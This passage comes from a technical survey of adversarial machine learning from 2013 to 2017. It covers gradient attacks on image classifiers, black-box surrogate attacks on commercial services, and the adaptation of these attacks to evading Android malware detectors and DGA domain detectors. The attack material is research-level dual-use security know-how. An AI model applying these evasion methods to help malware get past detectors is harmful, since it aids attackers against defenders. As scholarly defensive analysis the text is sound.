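Few pixels pass both tests on their own, so the attack searches for pairs. In an example by Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a derivative of 5 for the target class and 0.1 for the other classes combined, so it fails the second test. Another pixel has derivatives of −0.5 and −6, so it fails the first. Their sums, 4.5 and −5.9, pass both tests. At each step, the attack turns the best pair fully white, removes it from the search and recomputes the Jacobian, until the network outputs the target label or too many pixels have changed.

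On MNIST, the attack made the classifier assign the chosen class in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or 32 out of 784. This took about 16 steps and less than a second, with derivatives for all ten classes computed at each step. The changes were visible as bright specks. In an online test, people read about 90% of the altered digits correctly when less than 14.29% of the pixels had changed, compared with 95.3% of unaltered ones.

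Papernot and colleagues expected that changing fewer features would make attacks easier on inputs such as malware, which are harder to alter than images. They also mentioned GANs as a source of extra training data that might make classifiers more robust, but did not suggest using GANs for attacks.

The search over pairs does not scale, however. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner estimate that each step would take about $2^{36}$ operations on an ImageNet image. The success rate fell sharply without this search, so they counted the attack as failing on every ImageNet image.

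### Measuring the distance to the boundary

FGSM is also poorly suited to measuring robustness, because it applies a perturbation of a size chosen in advance, even when a smaller one would change the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues wanted to compare the robustness of different networks, which requires finding the smallest change that alters the label.

For a linear classifier with two classes, that change has an exact formula. If the score is $f(x) = w\cdot x + b$ and the boundary lies at zero, the shortest way across is perpendicular to the boundary:

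$$r = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w.$$

The toy classifier has a score of 1 at the input $(1,1)$, and $\|w\|_2^2$ is $9 + 4 = 13$. The formula gives $r = (-0.23,\,0.15)$, a move of length 0.28, which lands exactly on the boundary. The FGSM step of 0.3 along each coordinate was 0.42 long.

A deep network isn't linear, so the algorithm, called DeepFool, treats it as linear at the current point, takes the step, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. With more than two classes, it estimates the distance to the boundary with every other class $k$ as

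$$\frac{|f_k - f_{\hat k}|}{\|\nabla f_k - \nabla f_{\hat k}\|_2},$$

where $\hat k$ is the original label, and moves towards the nearest. At the end it lengthens the whole change by 2% to make sure that the image crosses the boundary. This takes one gradient per class at each step, or ten for CIFAR-10, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues usually needed fewer than three steps.

For GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, DeepFool's changes averaged 0.19% of the image's own $L_2$ norm. FGSM needed 4.7% to fool the network on 90% of images, about 25 times as much. This comparison slightly favors DeepFool because FGSM controls the $L_\infty$ norm, not the $L_2$ norm. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, FGSM's changes were still about two to three times as large as DeepFool's when measured in the $L_\infty$ norm. DeepFool took 0.8 seconds per ImageNet image, and FGSM took 0.08.

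DeepFool cannot target a class chosen by the attacker, and it stops just past the decision boundary, where the network is least confident. It also depends on usable gradients, which a defence published in 2015 had removed.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Defensive distillation is a defence that trains two networks of the same shape. The last layer of a classifier, the softmax, turns raw scores called logits into probabilities. An engineer trains the first network with its logits divided by a "temperature" $T$, such as 100, then trains the second at the same temperature to match the first one's probabilities. When the second network is used, $T$ is set back to 1. Its logits are then about 100 times larger than usual, and its probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero. Defensive distillation reduced the success rate of existing attacks from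 95% to 0.5%.

Carlini and Wagner showed that the adversarial examples were still there, and that the attacks had only lost their way to them. Biggio and colleagues had met the same trouble in 2013 and added their density term, whereas Carlini and Wagner computed the attack from the logits, $Z$, before the softmax flattens them. Their $L_2$ attack solves

$$\min_{w}\; \|x' - x\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x'),\qquad x' = \tfrac12(\tanh(w)+1),$$

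$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big).$$

The hyperbolic tangent lies between −1 and 1, so $x'$ is a valid image for any $w$, and the attacker can use an ordinary optimiser without clipping. The function $f$ measures how far the logit of the target class $t$ is below the highest logit among the other classes. If the highest other logit is 7 and the target's is 2, $f$ is 5. When the margin $\kappa$ is zero, $f$ is zero once the target's logit matches the highest other logit. A larger $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the target's logit is higher by that amount, so the classifier makes the mistake with more confidence.

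*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* calls $f$ a margin loss and describes it as the only difference from the problem that Szegedy and colleagues posed with L-BFGS. With $\kappa = 0$, $f$ is zero once the attack succeeds, so the optimization then only reduces the distance to the original image. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, and its gradient varies too much. Carlini and Wagner found that this gradient averaged about one millionth at the original image but one half at the nearest adversarial example, so no constant $c$ can balance the two terms along the whole path. In their tests on MNIST, attacks using cross-entropy always succeeded, but their changes to the image were about a quarter larger than those made with the margin loss.

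Carlini and Wagner's attack takes a lot of computation. In their tests, they tried 20 values of $c$ for each image and ran 10,000 steps for each value, or 200,000 gradient computations in total. They note that a tenth of the steps usually comes close to the best result. Their $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, although none took more than a few minutes per image.

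The Carlini–Wagner attack required heavy computation, but it reached the chosen class for every image, on both ordinary and distilled networks. For a randomly chosen target class on ImageNet, FGSM succeeded 2% of the time. The iterative sign attack succeeded 99% of the time with somewhat larger changes than Carlini–Wagner, so the heavier optimisation gained little under the $L_\infty$ norm. It helped more under the $L_2$ and $L_0$ norms, where the changes were two to ten times smaller than those from the best earlier attacks.

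### Projected gradient descent

By 2017, there were several attacks and several defences, and each defence had mostly faced the attacks that its designers happened to choose. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, looked for one attack that could stand in for all those that use gradients. They settled on projected gradient descent (PGD):

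$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes and $\Pi$ returns the image to the nearest permitted point. For an $L_\infty$ budget, this projection is the clipping that Kurakin and colleagues used, so the formula describes the same iterative attack. Mądry and colleagues changed the starting point, choosing it at random within the budget, and could restart the attack from a new one.

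Madry et al. used random restarts to check whether gradient steps get stuck in poor solutions. For several images, they ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points. The runs ended at many points that were far apart but had almost the same loss. They conjectured from these experiments, without a proof, that no attack using only gradients would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. They acknowledged that isolated worse points might exist.

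In a 2013 paper, Biggio and colleagues had also used repeated steps with a projection back into a permitted region, applying them to malicious PDF files. Mądry and colleagues don't cite that paper.

| Attack | What it limits | Gradient computations per image |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Largest change to a pixel | 1 |
| Iterative FGSM | Largest change to a pixel | 20, at $\varepsilon = 16/255$ |
| JSMA | Number of pixels changed | About 16 steps, each with all ten classes (MNIST) |
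| DeepFool | Euclidean distance | One per class per step, usually under three steps |
| Carlini–Wagner | Euclidean distance, in its main version | Up to 200,000 |
| PGD | Largest change to a pixel | 20 (CIFAR-10) to 2,000 (MNIST, 100 steps from 20 starts) |

### How much linearity explains

Several of these experiments also fit the linear explanation. Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit rose almost linearly along a straight line from original images to adversarial ones, with a correlation above 0.9. DeepFool would need one step on a truly linear classifier, and it needed only one or two more on deep networks.

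Other results fit the linear explanation less well. FGSM's effect on ImageNet hardly grew between the smallest budgets and 32, whereas if the loss were linear over the whole budget, doubling $\varepsilon$ would double the damage to the score. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial changes that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and the match with the gradient weakened as the budget increased. The many adversarial changes they found for a single image were nearly at right angles to one another, which is hard to reconcile with one dominant direction.

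*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption directly. A network built from ReLUs divides the space of images into regions and is exactly linear inside each one. The researchers computed every region that a straight line from an image to its FGSM version passes through. If the linear explanation were literally true, the line would stay in one region or a few, but it crossed many, and the FGSM direction tended to cross more than random directions did. They concluded that this falsified the explanation's basic assumption.

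That conclusion holds for the strict form of the assumption. But a path made of many short straight pieces can still run close to a straight line overall, so the result does not contradict the correlation that Carlini and Wagner measured. Linearity seems to explain well why a quick single step so often works at small budgets, but it explains much less about larger budgets or about which changes are worst for a network. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy wrote that their hypothesis did not account for all of the maxout network's mistakes.

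### One pattern for most images

In a linear spam filter, adding the same good words lowers the score of every message. If a deep network behaves roughly like a linear classifier, a single pattern might fool it on many images. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found such patterns, almost invisible, for the best networks of the time.

*Adversarial Examples* gives the two conditions that a universal perturbation $v$ must meet:

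$$\|v\|_p \le \xi,\qquad \mathbb{P}_{x\sim\mu}\big(\hat k(x+v)\neq\hat k(x)\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The first condition keeps the pattern within a budget $\xi$. The second requires the pattern to change the network's label $\hat k$ on at least a share $1-\delta$ of images drawn from the distribution $\mu$. This share, called the fooling rate, differs slightly from the attack success rate because it counts any change of label, even if the network's original answer was wrong.

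The algorithm builds the pattern up from a set of training images:

1. Start with $v = 0$ and take the first image.
2. If adding $v$ already changes the label, go on to the next image.
3. If not, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that takes this image across the boundary, and add it to $v$.
4. Project $v$ back into the budget, and go on to the next image.
5. Repeat the whole pass until the fooling rate is high enough.

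According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, a single pattern applied to all images reached fooling rates of about 80% or more when limited to 4% of an image's norm. DeepFool, which computes a separate change for each image, averaged 0.19% and 0.27% on two ImageNet networks, so the shared pattern required roughly 15 to 20 times as much distortion. The shared pattern also fooled networks other than the one used to compute it.

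The attacker now does all the gradient computations in advance and attacks each new image by adding the same precomputed perturbation. This means solving a single problem over a whole dataset, as in training an attack generator, although a generator that adapts its change to each image might need less distortion.

### Adversarial training and the GAN game

FGSM required little enough computation to make adversarial training practical. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained a network on the average of its loss on each normal digit and its loss on the FGSM version of that digit, recomputing the altered digits as the network changed. Its error on FGSM digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. A version of the procedure also lowered the error on normal digits, from 0.94% to 0.84%. Training on digits with random noise of the same size gave almost no protection.

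Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got a different result when they gave trained networks five more rounds of training on FGSM images. One network's error on normal MNIST digits rose from 1% to 4.4%, and robustness sometimes fell. Training on DeepFool's smaller changes improved both accuracy and robustness. They suspected that FGSM had changed some digits so much that they belonged to another class. They also noted that the two teams had used different training procedures.

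There was a more serious problem with the 17.9%, which is that it measures resistance to FGSM alone. Mądry and colleagues found that with large budgets, networks trained on FGSM examples learned to recognise that narrow set of changes and had no resistance to PGD. They proposed to train against the worst change within the budget instead:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; \mathcal{L}(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

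For each batch of images, the PGD attack carries out the inner maximisation by searching for the changes that increase the loss most. The outer minimisation is then an ordinary training step on the altered images, with those changes held fixed. By Danskin's theorem, this step is in a direction that reduces the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the search finds the true maximum. A ReLU network does not quite meet either condition, but the loss fell steadily in practice. With seven PGD steps per image, as for CIFAR-10, each training step takes about eight times as many gradient computations as usual.

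This formula and the GAN formula both set a minimum against a maximum, but they describe different games:

| | Adversarial training | GAN |
|---|---|---|
| Who minimises, over what | The classifier, over its weights | The generator, over its weights |
| Who maximises, over what | The attacker, over a separate change to each image | The discriminator, over its weights |
| Limit on the maximiser | The perturbation budget | None in the original formula, beyond what the network can represent |
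| What the engineer keeps | The classifier | Usually the generator |

The attacker in adversarial training has no weights to train. PGD starts over on every image, and its changes are not reused after the training step. In a GAN, both networks learn and keep their updated weights for the next round. An ideally trained GAN ends with a discriminator that outputs ½ for every input, but no formula gives the best achievable loss in adversarial training, which depends on the data, the perturbation budget and the size of the network. Mądry and colleagues found that a small network trained against PGD could fail completely and give every image the same label.

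Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy noticed the resemblance, writing that adversarial training can be seen as learning to play an adversarial game. Goodfellow had published the GAN paper only six months earlier, but neither their paper nor the one by Mądry and colleagues cites it. Goodfellow and his coauthors also noticed a practical obstacle to a real game. The sign function is flat almost everywhere, so when a classifier is trained on FGSM examples, its gradient doesn't account for how the attacker will react to a change in its weights. They tried smoother attacks that allow the gradient to account for this, but the benefit was smaller.

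Training against PGD worked much better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, the network of Mądry and colleagues classified 98.8% of normal digits correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, PGD with 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 brightness steps out of 255, accuracy was 87.3% on normal images and 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. A normally trained network of the same design reached 95.2% on normal images, so training against PGD lowered accuracy on them by about eight points.

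The measured accuracy depended heavily on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against FGSM, which overstated its robustness by ten points. It scored 46.8% against PGD steps on Carlini and Wagner's loss, close to the result for ordinary PGD, which supports the conjecture that gradient attacks converge on similar damage. When the attacker computed the changes on a separately trained copy, the original network scored 64.2%. On MNIST, accuracy dropped sharply when the attacker's budget rose slightly above the 0.3 used in training.

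### What the gradient attacks left unsolved

By the middle of 2017, an attacker had to choose between speed and strength. FGSM needed only one gradient per image but often failed, especially with a chosen target or against a network trained to resist it. Attacks that rarely failed needed from about twenty to many thousands of gradients per image. Carlini and Wagner point out that a few minutes hardly matters to someone who wants to fool one system once. The time does matter to someone who needs a new adversarial example for every training image at every pass through the data.

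Except for universal perturbations, each attack also had to be computed from scratch for every image. All of them, including universal perturbations, used gradients from a network that the attacker could inspect. Changes computed on one network often worked on another, but less reliably. On CIFAR-10, a network's accuracy was 45.8% when the changes were computed on that network and 64.2% when they were computed on another.

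Pixel norms were a further weakness because they do not measure what a person would notice, and Mądry and colleagues called for better notions of similarity. They criticised an earlier defence for reporting 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, since a norm that lets an attacker change each pixel by more than 0.5 permits turning every picture into the same flat grey. A norm can also rule out changes that nobody would mind, such as shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel, which may alter many of its values by a large amount.

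A small norm doesn't make an altered image look natural. Papernot and colleagues noticed that neighbouring pixels always differed more in their altered digits than in real ones, which would make the altered digits easy to detect. They also ran their attack on a completely black image, and for four of the ten target classes (0, 2, 3 and 5) the result was recognisable as the target digit. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with a stronger attack, which was better at finding the smallest change, and none of the digits was recognisable. None of these attacks included a term like the mimicry term that Biggio and colleagues had used in 2013 to draw their samples towards real data.

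## Attacking models that cannot be inspected, 2013–2017

### Examples that work on other models

The operator of an online classifier normally shows users only its answers, so an attacker cannot compute its gradients. The attacker can use a surrogate model instead, because adversarial examples that fool one model often fool others, a property called transferability. Szegedy and colleagues had found that an image altered to fool one network could also fool another, even one trained on a different subset of the data.

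Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested whether adversarial examples also transfer between different kinds of model. They trained five kinds on MNIST digits: deep networks, logistic regression, linear SVMs, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no tests, and a nearest-neighbour classifier assigns the label of the most similar training example. Because neither has a gradient, the team adapted the attack for each. For trees, they looked for a nearby end point with a different label and changed only the pixels tested on the way there. For nearest neighbours, they replaced the single closest example with a smooth weighted average.

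They first trained five models of each kind on separate sets of 10,000 digits. Examples made on one logistic regression fooled the others more than 94% of the time, and the rate for deep networks was at least 49%. Transfer between kinds varied more. Examples made on logistic regression fooled the SVM 91.43% of the time and the tree 87.42%, while the deep network's error rate ranged from 0.82% to 38.27% depending on the source of the examples. A majority vote among all five models misclassified up to 44.14% of the examples. Results for examples made on trees are hard to compare with the rest, because the tree attack changed the digits only about a tenth as much in total.

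### Why a chosen label rarely transfers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, extended the study of transferable examples from MNIST's ten classes to ImageNet's 1,000. They used five well-known networks and 100 photographs that all five classified correctly. For targeted attacks, they assigned each photograph a wrong label far in meaning from the true one. They made each adversarial example using either one network or four together, then tested it on a network they had not used to make it.

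| Examples made on | Goal | Distortion (root mean square, in steps of 255) | Success on a network not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | Any wrong label | 1.2–1.6 | 0–16% |
| One network | Any wrong label | About 23 | 61–95% |
| Four networks | Any wrong label | About 17 | 94–100% |
| One network | Chosen label | About 23 | 0–4% |
| One network | Chosen label | About 31 | 0–5% |
| Four networks | Chosen label | About 30 | 11–46% |

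The smallest changes always fooled the network they were computed on but almost never fooled another. Fooling other networks required much more distortion, and more than is usual now, since a change within the common $L_\infty$ budget of 16/255 has a root mean square of at most 16 steps. Random noise of about 23 steps left every network at least 66% accurate, so size alone does not explain the transfer.

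Images altered to make one network give a chosen label almost never produced that label on other networks, even at larger distortions. To investigate, Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that five networks gave across a plane through the space of images. The plane passed through a photograph of an anemone fish and extended along one network's gradient and a random direction. The region labelled "anemone fish" had nearly the same border for all five networks, so a change that crossed it for one network often crossed it for the others. Farther out, the networks disagreed about the labels. Each network assigned at most 21 of the 1,000 labels across the whole plane. A one-step attack moves along a single line, so it will seldom reach the chosen label even on the network whose gradient it follows. The maps cover only one photograph, so they illustrate this explanation but do not prove it.

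The networks share many of their mistakes. When two networks both misclassified an example made on VGG-16, one of the five, they gave it the same wrong label between 13% and 40% of the time, even though 999 wrong labels were possible. But an attacker who picks a label in advance is unlikely to pick one of these shared labels.

Attacking several networks at once improves the odds. If $p_i(t\mid x')$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to the target class $t$, the attack solves

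$$\min_{x'}\; -\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,p_i(t\mid x')\Big)+\lambda\,d(x,x'),$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1 and $d$ measures the distortion. Liu and colleagues weighted their four networks equally and set $\lambda$ to 0, so that only the size and number of the steps limited the distortion. The idea is that an image that several networks misclassify in the same way probably doesn't depend on the quirks of any one of them. On a slice through one such image, the regions with the target label overlapped for the four networks, and the fifth network had a smaller region with that label in the same place.

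They also submitted images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model, training data and list of labels they did not know. Of the targeted images made using four networks, 76% received labels unrelated to the true content, and 18% received labels close to the target. For images made using VGG-16 alone, the figures were 57% and 2%. The team judged by eye which labels were close. For one picture of a rose hip with the target "stupa", a Buddhist monument, Clarifai returned the labels "Buddha", "gold" and "temple".

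It is still unclear why adversarial examples transfer. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy suggested that different models learn similar weights and so have similar weak directions, but Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost at right angles. According to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), Ilyas and colleagues later traced the vulnerability to the dataset, which they said contains fragile patterns that help to predict the label and that models of any design learn. *Security and Privacy for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) still describes the causes as poorly understood, and notes that transfer does not always occur.

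### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

Liu and colleagues could download networks trained on ImageNet. An attacker who has no suitable network must train a surrogate, and that normally takes a large set of labelled data. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, got the labels from the target instead. Graham-Cumming's "evil" spam filter had also learned from its target's answers, but the new procedure chose which inputs to send as well:

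1. Collect a few typical inputs, such as ten examples of each digit.
2. Choose a design for the surrogate that suits the task.
3. Send every input in the collection to the target and record the label it returns.
4. Train the surrogate on these labels.
5. Make one new input from each old one, add the new inputs to the collection, and go back to step 3.
6. After several rounds, run a gradient attack on the surrogate and send the results to the target.

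Step 5 uses the surrogate's Jacobian, the table of derivatives that also drives JSMA. If $S_\rho$ is the collection after $\rho$ rounds, $F$ the surrogate and $\tilde O(x)$ the target's label for $x$, the next collection is

$$S_{\rho+1}=\{x+\lambda\,\text{sign}(J_F[\tilde O(x)]) : x\in S_\rho\}\cup S_\rho.$$

The term $J_F[\tilde O(x)]$ is the row of derivatives for the label that the target returned. Each pixel moves by $\lambda$, usually 0.1, in whichever direction raises the surrogate's output for that label. The aim is to query the target on inputs where the surrogate's output is changing. When the team instead chose new inputs by adding random noise, the surrogate failed to learn.

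The target only has to return labels. It doesn't need a gradient, since the attacker differentiates the surrogate.

The collection doubles in every round, so 100 starting digits require 6,400 queries after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues reduced this to 2,000 by doubling the collection for three rounds and then adding only 400 randomly selected points per round. They also reversed the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds, which made the surrogate agree with the target more often.

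The researchers tested the attack on three commercial services that train a classifier on a customer's data and then use it to classify new inputs. They trained each target themselves by uploading the MNIST training set, but they could not see inside the resulting model. The classifier trained by MetaMind, a deep-learning service, was 94.97% accurate. A surrogate that started from 150 MNIST test digits was 81.20% accurate, and MetaMind's model misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM examples made on it. Another surrogate, which started from 100 digits that the researchers drew with a laptop trackpad, was only 67.00% accurate, but MetaMind's model still misclassified 78.72% of its examples.

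For the models hosted by Amazon and Google, both about 92% accurate on normal digits, they compared two types of surrogate:

| Queries | Amazon, deep surrogate | Amazon, logistic regression surrogate | Google, deep surrogate | Google, logistic regression surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.44% | 96.19% | 84.50% | 88.94% |
| 2,000, with both refinements | 95.68% | 95.83% | 91.57% | 97.72% |
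| 6,400 | 96.78% | 96.43% | 97.17% | 92.05% |

Amazon's documentation showed that its service used logistic regression, and adversarial examples transfer best between models of that kind. This probably explains why the simpler surrogate did so well with only 800 queries. Google did not disclose its method.

All these rates are for $\varepsilon=0.3$, a large change even for MNIST, and transfer depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. Against a network the team had trained locally, the success rate was 85.22% at $\varepsilon=0.5$ but only 22.35% at $\varepsilon=0.25$. Liu and colleagues also pointed out that the attackers had controlled the target's training and test data, which was not the case in the Liu team's test on Clarifai.

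The surrogate attack also got past some defences that had stopped direct attacks. Defensive distillation flattens the target's gradients, but the surrogate's remain usable, and FGSM examples made on a surrogate fooled distilled networks at every temperature tested. Against a network adversarially trained with $\varepsilon=0.15$, FGSM with $\varepsilon=0.3$ succeeded 10.12% of the time when applied directly to the target, but 38.54% of the time when the examples came from a surrogate. The attacker's greater success with less access suggests that the training had hidden the useful gradient without removing the adversarial examples. Training with $\varepsilon=0.3$ reduced the surrogate attack's success to 1.31%.

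Other black-box attacks do not use a surrogate model. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) describes methods that use many queries to estimate the target's gradient or decision boundary.

### From pixels to Android apps

In the same year, *Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks for Malware Classification* (Grosse, Papernot and colleagues, 2016) adapted JSMA, an image attack, to detectors of malicious Android apps. Papernot and McDaniel, who had helped design both JSMA and the surrogate procedure, were among the authors, so in this case the method passed directly from image recognition to security.

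Grosse and colleagues used DREBIN, a collection of 129,013 apps, of which 5,560 are malicious. It describes each app by 545,333 binary features, such as whether the app requests access to the camera or contains a particular network address. A malicious app has 62 of these features on average. The researchers knew of no public neural-network detector of this kind, so they trained their own. A network with two hidden layers of 200 units each was about 98% accurate.

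The saliency map becomes simpler with only two classes. The probabilities of "benign" and "malicious" add up to 1, so any change that raises one lowers the other by the same amount. The attack only has to find the feature with the largest derivative for the benign class:

$$i=\arg\max_{j\in I,\;X_j=0}\frac{\partial F_{\text{benign}}(X)}{\partial X_j}.$$

The condition $X_j=0$ restricts the attack to features that the app does not yet have. Like the PDF attack by Biggio and colleagues, it only adds features, because removing one could mean deleting code or a permission that the app relies on. The set $I$ further limits the attack to features of the manifest, a file in which every app declares its components and the permissions it requests. Adding one of these features takes an extra line in the manifest and does not change the app's code.

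A gradient predicts the effect of small changes, but a binary feature, unlike a pixel, can only jump from 0 to 1, and the other derivatives may be quite different after the jump. For example, two permissions might each look harmless alone but suspicious together. The attack therefore adds one feature at a time and recomputes the derivatives after each addition. It stops when the detector labels the app benign, the app has 20 new features, or no permitted feature has a positive derivative. The budget limits the number of changes because every change has size 1, which would make an $L_\infty$ budget meaningless.

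With full access to the detector, the attack got between 35.31% and 84.05% of previously detected malware past it, depending on the network. The paper's summary gives the lowest rate as 50%, but its results include three networks with lower rates. The attack added between 10 and 18 features on average. JSMA had reached 97.10% on MNIST, and Grosse and colleagues attributed the difference to the restrictions on what the attack could change.

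Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They retrained the detector on manifest features alone, hoping to leave the attacker fewer features to change, but the attack's success rate rose from about 62% to as much as 99%. The features taken from the code, which the attack could not change, had apparently been protecting the detector. Other defences also tend to help less for malware than for images. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) compared twelve attacks and four defences, and found that every defence except adversarial training performed worse on malware than on images.

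Malware detectors are in one respect easier to attack than ImageNet classifiers. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* notes that targeted and untargeted attacks are the same for a detector, because it has only two classes. The attacker therefore avoids the difficulty of making a chosen label transfer from one model to another.

### Where the surrogate and the target disagree

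A malware author rarely has the full access that Grosse and colleagues assumed. Black-box attacks on malware detectors existed by 2016, but they were slow. Papernot and colleagues describe a genetic algorithm by Xu and others that took six days to find 500 malicious files that evaded detection. It also needed the detector's scores as well as its labels. The obvious alternative was to attack a surrogate of the detector, but the success of such an attack depends on how well the surrogate matches the detector on altered inputs.

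A surrogate's accuracy on ordinary inputs is a poor guide to how well its adversarial examples transfer. In a test on traffic signs, Papernot and colleagues trained three surrogates for one target. Examples from a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from surrogates with 71.42%. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, FGSM fooled the surrogates on more than 98% of the signs but the target on only 64% to 69%.

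The procedure gives the surrogate little chance to learn about such inputs. In the basic version, when the target labels an image correctly, step 5 changes the image to raise the surrogate's output for the true class, whereas FGSM changes it to lower that output. Reversing the sign of $\lambda$ adds some points in the attack's direction, which may be one reason it raised a surrogate's agreement with a deep network from 78.01% to 89.28%. Papernot and colleagues offered a different reason, that repeated steps in one direction push pixels out of their valid range.

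In either version, the attacker stops training the surrogate before making the adversarial examples, so the surrogate is never corrected with the target's outputs on those examples. This matters more for an attack generator, which is trained to find inputs that the surrogate gets wrong and can learn to exploit errors that the target does not share. The attacker can avoid this by sending the generator's examples to the target during training and updating the surrogate with the target's outputs, as MalGAN does and AdvGAN later did under the name "dynamic distillation".

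## The first GAN-based attacks: domain names and malware, 2016–2017

### Domain names written by a GAN

Malware on an infected computer usually has to contact its operator's server for instructions. If the server's address never changed, defenders could block it. Many malware families therefore use a domain generation algorithm (DGA), which can produce tens of thousands of new domain names a day from a starting number, or seed. The operator runs the same algorithm from the same seed and registers one of the names, while the defender has to block them all. But most of these names look odd, such as "dpmdbwwcmpk.com" from the Ramnit family, and a classifier can learn to recognise them from the letters alone.

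*DeepDGA* (Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar, October 2016) described a GAN that generates domain names that classifiers for detecting algorithmically generated domains tend to miss. The researchers worked at the security company Endgame, and their purpose was partly defensive. They wanted to automatically find names that a detector misses and then retrain the detector on them.

GANs suit this task unusually well because a DGA detector and a GAN's discriminator both have to tell generated names from real ones. Training an ordinary GAN on real domain names therefore already trains its generator to evade a detector.

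Anderson and colleagues began with an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder network that compresses an input into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and a decoder network that is trained to rebuild the input from it. Training on Alexa's list of the million most popular websites took about 14 hours on one graphics processor. The encoder detects patterns of two or three characters and passes them to a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer, which processes a sequence in order and retains information from earlier steps. The decoder roughly reverses this process. It copied names poorly, turning "mousebreath" into "metbrslamtl", but Anderson and colleagues considered this good enough because they wanted new names with similar statistics.

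They then froze both networks and reused them as the two halves of a GAN. The decoder already turned embeddings into names, so it became a generator once they put a layer in front of it that turns 20 random numbers into an embedding. The encoder became a discriminator once they added a logistic regression layer that judges whether the embedding belongs to a real name. Only the two new layers were left to train. The generator's new layer computes

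$$y = a\cdot v_{\max} + (1-a)\cdot v_{\min},\qquad a=\sigma(Wx+b),$$

where $x$ is the list of random numbers, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$ hold the lowest and highest value of each coordinate among the embeddings of real names. If a coordinate runs from −2 to 4 for real names, an $a$ of 0.25 gives −0.5. Every generated embedding thus lies inside a box that contains all the real ones, and the generator only has to learn which parts of the box to use.

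This design also helps with the difficulty GANs have with discrete data. The decoder outputs continuously varying probabilities for the characters at each position, and sampling from them at the end produces a name.

Training went in rounds, each of which took about seven minutes:

1. Generate 12,800 names from random numbers.
2. Train the logistic regression layer to separate real names from generated ones, including a sample of names from earlier rounds.
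3. Hold that layer fixed and train the generator's layer until the discriminator takes its names for real.
4. Start again.

The sample from earlier rounds guards against mode collapse. A discriminator that still remembers the generator's old names forces it to find new ones.

Anderson and colleagues tested whether the names would also get past an unrelated detector, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. It used hand-picked features, such as a name's length, its ratio of vowels to consonants and the share of its letters that form words. The forest did worse after each of the first three rounds, and a fourth made little difference. This was a demanding test of the generator because the forest had trained on DeepDGA's own names.

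When Anderson and colleagues trained a separate random forest for each algorithm, the one for DeepDGA missed about 1 name in 14. The one for pykspa, the next hardest algorithm to detect, missed about 1 in 106. A single forest trained on DeepDGA and ten older algorithms together caught only 48% of DeepDGA's names. They compare this with 98% for the next best algorithms and claim a 25-fold improvement. But their table gives 85% for pykspa, so the forest missed DeepDGA's names about 3.5 times as often as pykspa's.

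Retraining on the generated names helped detection only slightly. Anderson and colleagues left each of the ten older families out of the forest's training data in turn, then measured the share of that family's names the forest caught while wrongly flagging 1% of real names. Adding 10,000 DeepDGA names to the training data raised this share by four percentage points for three families and by one point for another. It lowered the share by two or three points for two families and did not change it for the other four. The table's last row gives an average rise from 0.68 to 0.70, but the ten rows above it average 0.82 before and 0.83 after.

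Anderson and colleagues cite the 2013 and 2014 image papers on adversarial examples for the idea of automatically finding a model's mistakes and training on them, and the GAN paper for the method. They say that they "somewhat conflate the use of GANs with the intent of adversarial examples", and that they use the term "adversarial examples" more broadly than usual, since their domain names are not altered versions of anything. None of their 26 references is to the earlier attacks on spam filters or PDF detectors. They mention an attack on the DREBIN collection of Android apps, but cite the paper on defensive distillation for it. This is probably a slip, since the description fits the work of Grosse and colleagues.

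### How MalGAN alters a feature vector

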